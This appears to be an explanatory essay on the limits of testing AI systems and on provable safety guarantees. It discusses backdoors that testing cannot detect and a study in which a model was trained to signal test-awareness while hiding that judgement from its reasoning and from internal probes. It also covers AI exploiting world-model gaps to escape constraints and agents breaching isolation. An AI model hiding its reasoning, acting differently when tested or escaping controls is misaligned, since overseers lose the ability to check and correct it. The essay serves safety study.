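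"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, for two simple kinds of network, even a tester who has all the weights and the training data can't tell whether there is a backdoor. These proofs assume that certain computational problems are hard, and they don't cover today's large language models. The theorems show that testing cannot rule out a backdoor in a model from someone the user has reason to distrust, but they don't imply that honest training produces such backdoors.

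The bank may be able to protect itself without finding the backdoor. It could add random noise to each application to disrupt the attacker's changes, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large those changes can be. It could require proof that the company followed an agreed training procedure and did not tamper with the random numbers, but that is little help if the bank hired the company because it didn't know which procedure to use. Further training may not help, because some of these backdoors survive it.

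*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only corrupt the training labels is in a weaker position. The model has to learn the attacker's rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor from labelled examples. Training can't install a rule that no efficient learner can learn, and if training does install the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover it by running the same procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and was impossible to reconstruct.

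The defender needs full access to the model and examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and those examples may become available only after an attack. The theorem concerns recovering the rule from those examples and doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three counts only passes and failures, so it ignores how likely a prompt that passed was to fail. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produced a safe answer in testing may have a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful one when it is run again. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to predict failures that had not yet occurred. For a specific harmful answer, they could calculate the probability directly from the model's probabilities for each word. For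 harmful answers in general, they estimated it from 100 or more answers to each prompt.

They found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If p is the probability for the riskiest prompt in n, a graph of ln(−ln p) against ln n is roughly a straight line for large n. They fitted this line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extended it. In the following invented example, −ln p halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

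| Number of prompts | −ln p | Chance that the riskiest prompt produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see no failure, but the forecast clearly indicates a risk of failure in wider use.

Jones and colleagues tried this method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability of a harmful response to the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and it was too low 34 per cent of the time. Other forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set. Popular models receive billions of prompts, and nobody has checked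 the method at that scale because it would be too expensive.

The method still assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. It also assumes that the line stays straight, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out is false for many common distributions. The paper also warns that the forecast may be far too low if a kind of task is common enough to turn up in use but too rare to turn up in the tests, because the line then describes only the other tasks. In one of its examples with natural prompts, the riskiest cases in use lay above the line.

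A backdoor is an extreme case of this. Its trigger prompts produce the bad behaviour almost every time, but all other prompts may show no sign of it, which would leave testers no near misses to extrapolate from. A model that recognises tests could also be much less likely to misbehave in them than in real use.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that results on a random 30 per cent of its 7,725 prompts reliably forecast results on the other 70 per cent. But the prompts include 25 paraphrases of each request, so nearly every request must have appeared in both parts. Forecasting results for new paraphrases of the same requests is much easier than forecasting them for kinds of request the testers never considered.

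### Searching for failures

Testers can also look for failures deliberately, by adjusting a prompt step by step to make a harmful answer more likely or by retraining the model to bring out a hidden behaviour. This can find failures that random testing would almost always miss, and one example is enough to show that a failure is possible.

Jones and colleagues note that searches for prompts that make a model fail are prone to two kinds of error. They can find failures so rare that no user would encounter them, and they can miss common ones because they try the wrong kinds of prompt or stop too early. A search that finds nothing also can't be used to estimate the failure rate, since its prompts are not a random sample of real use. No efficient search that only queries the model can find the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

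### Looking inside the model

A tester who can read a network's internal activity doesn't have to rely on its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used simple classifiers called linear probes to read this activity in six open-weight models. In all six, a probe at the best layer distinguished test prompts from prompts in real use with an AUROC above 0.7.

But a probe may distinguish two sets of prompts without showing whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. To check this, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it judged that it was being tested, and to leave that judgement out of its written reasoning.

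In one setting, the symbol appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5 per cent of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the instructions stated that this was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3 per cent. This suggests that the symbol follows the model's judgement of whether it is being tested, and this model recognises exam questions far more readily than safety tests.

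The researchers then used the model's internal activity to try to predict the symbol before it appeared. They tried ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate internal activity into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about such activity. None was consistently better than chance, although the model relied on obvious clues such as the form of an exam question. The researchers had built all these tools on the original model, before it learned to use the symbol. Tools fitted to the altered model might do better, but a tester examining an ordinary model has no such symbol to fit them to.

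## What can a design-independent bound guarantee, and on what premises?

Testers who control the information that reaches a model may be able to limit what it can do, even if they can't find a backdoor or understand the model's internal activity. The simplest such guarantee concerns guessing a secret.

### Guessing a secret

Suppose a lock opens only to a secret string of k bits, which its owner chose by tossing a fair coin k times. A system with no information about the secret makes g guesses, and after each guess the lock either opens or stays shut. However the system works, its chance of opening the lock is at most

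g/2^k.

The system may base each guess on the earlier replies, but every reply is the same until it succeeds, so its program fixes the whole list of guesses in advance. The list has at most g different entries, and the secret is equally likely to be any of the 2^k strings, so the chance that the secret is on the list is at most g/2^k. A system that uses random numbers in effect picks one such list at random, so the same bound applies.

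At a trillion guesses a second, a system can make about 3.2 × 10²¹ guesses in a century. A 128-bit secret has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance of guessing it is about 10⁻¹⁷. A superintelligence can't improve on this chance, and a program that counts up from zero achieves it, so the bound is tight. Testing could never support such a figure, because by the rule of three it would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ century-long trials without a success.

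A trillion guesses a second is a premise about hardware. If the system could check its guesses without the lock, the one-kilogram computer in Lloyd's calculation could try every 128-bit string in less than a millionth of a second. The premise is unnecessary if the lock itself limits the number of guesses. A bank card that stops working after three wrong PINs gives a thief a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN, whatever computer the thief owns.

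The secret must also be random. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) write in *Provably safe systems* that the code protecting US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was eight zeros for 15 years. A random eight-digit code has 100 million possible values, but if the story is true, anyone who tried the obvious ones first would have found this code at once.

### What a leak costs

The system must have no information about the secret. Suppose instead that it receives a message of ℓ bits, which may depend on the secret in any way. The message has 2^ℓ possible versions, and the system can prepare a different list of g guesses for each. Together the lists contain at most 2^ℓ × g strings, so the chance of success is at most

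2^ℓ × g/2^k.

Each leaked bit can therefore double the chance. For the 128-bit secret and a century of guessing, the limits are:

| Bits leaked | Greatest possible chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 1 in 100 billion |
| 40 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 100 |
| 57 | No limit |

After 57 bits leak, as few as 71 may remain unknown, and a century is long enough to try every combination.

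This calculation counts the possible versions of the message, and mutual information would be the wrong substitute for that count. Suppose a fault reveals the whole secret one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. The average leak is only 1.28 bits, yet the system opens the lock at least one time in a hundred. Knowing only that the average leak is small therefore gives the owner no useful guarantee.

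Leaks are also easy to overlook. A lock might compare each guess with the secret one byte at a time and stop at the first mismatch. The time it takes then reveals how many leading bytes are right, so a guesser can find the 16 bytes of a 128-bit secret one after another, in at most 256 tries each, or 4,096 in total instead of about 10³⁸. Security researchers call such a leak a side channel. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a real case in which one program extracted a decryption key from another on the same computer by observing traces in a shared part of the processor's memory, even though the two ran in separate virtual machines meant to keep them apart.

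### Secrecy with and without a hardness assumption

Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that an encryption method called the one-time pad is secure against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. The sender and the receiver share a random key with as many bits as the message. The sender flips the message's bits wherever the key has a 1, and the receiver flips the same bits back.

For any encrypted text and any message of the same length, exactly one key turns the message into that text. All keys are equally likely, so the encrypted text gives no information about the message beyond its length. An eavesdropper who tried every key would obtain every possible message of that length, including "attack at dawn" and "attack at dusk", with no way to tell which one was sent.

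Shannon also proved that such perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages. To keep an eavesdropper from ruling out any message, the encrypted text must decrypt to every possible message under some key, and each key can decrypt it to only one message. Perfect secrecy for a one-gigabyte file therefore needs a one-gigabyte key, which the sender must never use again. In the 1940s Soviet agencies reused some of their pads, and American code-breakers read part of the traffic.

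Ordinary encryption uses a short key for a long message. AES can encrypt the same file with a 128-bit key, which leaves only 2^128 possible decryptions, nearly all of them gibberish. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every key and recognise the right one. The encrypted file in effect reveals the whole key, so the guessing bound no longer limits such an attacker. The file's security then rests only on the hardness assumption. If a person or an AI found a fast way to break AES, the file would no longer be secure, but a file encrypted with a one-time pad still would be.

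Even the one-time pad guarantees only secrecy. Someone who knows that the message ends in "dawn" can flip the right bits of the encrypted text so that it decrypts to end in "dusk", without knowing the key.

### What such theorems add to testing

A theorem that holds for every design can show that a system cannot do something, that any system that does it must have had certain information, or that no system can combine two particular properties.

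The guessing bound shows that a system cannot do something. Unlike a test result, it still holds if someone retrains the model or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Inspectors need to examine the bound's premises instead of the system, including how the owner generated the secret and what else is connected to the lock. Much of that work stays valid when a new model arrives.

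The same theorem can be used to infer the minimum information a successful system must have received. If a system opens the 128-bit lock with its first guess half the time, at least 127 bits about the secret must have reached it. The owner should therefore look for a leak rather than credit the system with an impressive ability, though the theorem doesn't show where the leak is.

The world-model theorem shows that an agent that does well enough at a wide range of goals must have learned how its world behaves, but it doesn't show that an agent that does badly has learned nothing. Suppose an examiner asks an agent to bet on whether a button opens a door, and its bets are no better than coin tosses. The agent may not know the answer, may have misunderstood the question, may have no interest in winning, or may be betting at random to hide what it knows. The record of bets would look the same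 in every case. An agent that tried to hide its knowledge by always making the worse bet, however, would reveal as much as one that always made the better bet.

Good performance can therefore prove that an agent has at least a certain amount of information, but poor performance can't prove that it has no more, so an upper limit has to come from the agent's inputs. If the owner of the lock tosses the coins after training has ended and lets nothing about the result reach the agent, we can conclude without questioning the agent that it has no information about the secret. This method can't rule out knowledge of dangerous chemistry, because a model's training data may include thousands of documents on the subject, or the model could work it out from ordinary textbooks.

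Shannon's result about key length shows that no cipher can have both short keys and perfect secrecy. If a company claims that no amount of computing could break its short-key cipher, a buyer can reject the claim without reading the algorithm. Testing could show only that nobody has broken the cipher yet. The cipher may still be excellent, and the buyer may not need perfect secrecy, but the company's engineers can stop looking for a design with both properties.

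### Programs that come with proofs

Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, want to use guarantees of this kind to control AI that is far more capable than people. In their proposal, people specify what a program may do, an AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple checker verifies the proof before the program runs.

People then don't have to trust the AI or understand its proof, because even a superintelligence can't prove something false. They have to trust the checker, which takes only about 300 lines of code for one widely used proof language. The proposal also calls for chips that physically can't run a program without a valid proof, and compares this limit to the physical laws that rule out perpetual motion. Drones, chip factories and machines that make DNA would need proofs before acting, so a terrorist with a capable AI would face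 an obstacle at every stage.

Because of the checker, the scheme does not depend on the design of the AI that writes the program, but the program must have a form that allows a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the program will generally not be a neural network, since the insides of language models look too messy to verify. They hope AI tools can work out what a trained network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

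In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) describes a toy example in which he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers and used an automatic method to turn what it had learned into a short program. They then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly, which no finite set of tests could have shown. But such a proof needs an exact definition of the task, and nobody has one for most of what people ask language models to do.

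Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof will be enough to ensure safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to make the system unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.

A proof can exist but be too long for anyone to find or store. A proof about a device with 300 bits of memory could go through its states one by one, but there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro underrate testing when they write that absence of evidence of risk "isn't evidence of its absence". Ten thousand clean tests are good evidence that random failures are rare, but poor evidence that an adversary can't find an untested input that causes a failure.

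### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more general scheme with three parts. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The world model is a description that engineers can inspect, separate from anything the AI may have learned. The guarantee can be a proof that harm never occurs or an upper limit on its probability.

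World models in this scheme range from simulators that nobody understands to models derived from the laws of physics. The top level has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The guessing bound comes close to that level, since it holds for every possible guesser. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly, by listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in each case, rather than predicting what the person will do.

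They also explain how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With an ε of one in 1,000, the guarantee is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. A guarantee of 95 per cent over a million steps needs an ε of about 5 in 100 million. By the rule of three, establishing that figure through testing would take about 60 million tests without a failure. The limits of testing therefore still apply, but engineers would be testing the world model, which they can reuse for the next AI.

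An ε measured in ordinary use may be far too low for a capable AI that is trying to escape its constraints. Omohundro warned that such a system would seek out situations where the model is inaccurate. He therefore recommended giving systems goals that make them want to obey their constraints, as well as proving that the constraints hold.

### Can training make dangerous systems unlikely?

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive a guarantee from how a system is trained. The predictor only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people act on its answers, so it has no incentive to shape events. A guardrail uses the predictor's estimates to withhold any answer that would make harm too likely.

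A harmful plan would get past the guardrail only if the predictor underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that predictors that err this way are extremely rare and that nothing in training favours them. They prove that if both assumptions hold, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

Yao's argument that safe policies are rare failed because training can find rare policies when it searches for them. Bengio and colleagues avoid this mistake by requiring that training doesn't search for harmful outcomes. Their argument still depends on the predictor's errors not having a common cause. Suppose a predictor must make 200 separate underestimates to be dangerous, each with a probability of one half. If they are independent, the chance of all 200 is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. If a single feature of the network lowers all 200 estimates, the chance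 of all 200 is the chance that training produces that feature.

The theorem doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or harm from honest mistakes. It also measures danger by what the training data imply, so it offers no protection against hazards the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet supplied a complete method for preparing the data as the theorem requires, which means separating every claim from the question of whether it is true.

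### The machine in the proof and the machine on the desk

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The verification guaranteed that certain bugs would not make the program fail, but not that the rover would land safely. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

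Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on about 36 trillion human cells over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Biologists also don't know what much of human RNA does, according to the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

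A comment on Dickson's post points out that some useful guarantees are much narrower. For example, engineers could ensure that a DNA machine can't make certain known pathogens by having it check each order against a list, which requires no model of the human body. Proving that this works may well be feasible, but the proof wouldn't cover a new pathogen missing from the list. In biology, at least, the guarantees within reach are much weaker than the ones people most want.

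Hardware can also depart from its specification. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an attack called Rowhammer. A proof based on a circuit diagram may show that a program can't change a certain memory cell. In the attack, the program rapidly changes the cells on either side, and the electrical disturbance alters the protected cell. The proof is still correct about the diagram, but the real chip doesn't behave like the diagram.

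Yudkowsky and Soares want developers to stop building superintelligence because they expect disaster by default. They don't ask developers to wait for a proof of safety, because they doubt that one is possible even in principle.

Dickson also asks how a user can know that the machine on the desk is the one in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't even check which program is answering. Omohundro had described a similar problem in software. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how to alter a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) so that it adds a backdoor to Unix and copies the alteration into later versions of itself. The backdoor would still be there even if someone proved that the source code of both Unix and the compiler was correct.

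### How much do the objections leave standing?

Omohundro accepted part of this criticism long before Dickson made it. He wrote in 2013 that theorems are only as good as the models behind them and that physical systems allow only probabilistic guarantees, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in any memory. Engineers can make such errors much rarer. The early Univac I computer, for instance, did every calculation twice in separate units and compared the results.

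Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify. They could also include the electrical behaviour of memory chips in their models and prove that a program never triggers Rowhammer. This would deal with a known attack, but an unknown one might exploit an effect that even the larger model leaves out.

He also argues that a proof doesn't always need a detailed simulation. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a weight on a spring can swing, for as long as it swings, without anyone calculating its path. This is a good reply to the claim that complex systems are always beyond proof. Desaguliers used the same kind of argument against gravity-driven wheels. But nobody has found a quantity like energy that could support such a proof about a harmful virus or a misleading message.

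Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least state theirs openly. They add that an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably only in a world predictable enough to model. But an attacker needs an accurate model of only one route to success, while a defender's model has to cover every route.

These objections show that someone has to check the premises of design-independent bounds for each real installation, and keep checking them, but they don't show that the bounds are false. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that supposedly isolated AI agents had reached outside systems. Those incidents violated the premise of isolation and didn't refute any theorem.

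### The state of the work in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, started a programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 under Dalrymple. One of its aims was to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies each output before it takes effect. By May 2026, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, according to Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, which puts more emphasis on making society resilient.

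The programme also cancelled its work on training specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to rapid improvement in general-purpose AI, which made better tools for the next generation of AI seem a more useful investment. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where verified software already has a good record. For example, the seL4 operating system core withstood prolonged attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The programme ends in late 2027.

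The newsletter *Progress in GSAI* (guaranteed safe AI) has also become less ambitious, and is now called *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* In the November and December 2025 edition, its author explains that the old name sounded like science fiction and that "guarantee" didn't suggest several imperfect layers of protection. He calls the failure of proofs to rule out side channels the "world-spec gap". A seminar series has kept the GSAI name, and Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, announced a talk on formal guarantees for frontier AI.

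Writing proofs is becoming much easier. The newsletter reports a study in which language models had to write programs with proofs for more than 12,000 formal specifications. They succeeded 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27 per cent in Lean, which is popular with mathematicians. On the easier task of verifying programs in Dafny, success rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. An edition from early 2026 describes a small system that runs an AI model on top of seL4.

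Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it easier to decide what to prove. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions. Specifying that nobody may log in to a computer without valid credentials is fairly simple. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is far harder, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances.

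### Ability, conduct and harm

A proof that a system can't do one thing doesn't show how it will behave otherwise. A system that can't guess a lock's combination may still lie to the owner to get it. Or it may have no interest in the lock but give its users terrible investment advice, and a bound on guessing can't distinguish it from an honest adviser.

A limit on information doesn't limit harm either. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, even if the question is whether to launch a missile. A short password can give access to enormous resources, while a terabyte of random digits is usually harmless.

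Still, a tight limit on outputs can make it possible to check for harm. Suppose an AI controls a valve in a chemical plant and can choose between only two settings, once an hour. Over a day it can produce 2^24, or about 17 million, different sequences of settings. Engineers could simulate all of them, from every normal starting condition they consider relevant, and confirm that the pressure never becomes dangerous. The AI then couldn't use the valve to cause dangerous pressure that day, however intelligent or hostile it was.

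The engineers wouldn't need to know anything about the AI's design. They would need an accurate simulation of the plant and would have to make sure the valve was the AI's only connection to the outside world. If the AI could also send the plant's manager a page of advice each day, there would be far too many possible pages to check, and the engineers would have to predict what the manager would do after reading each one.
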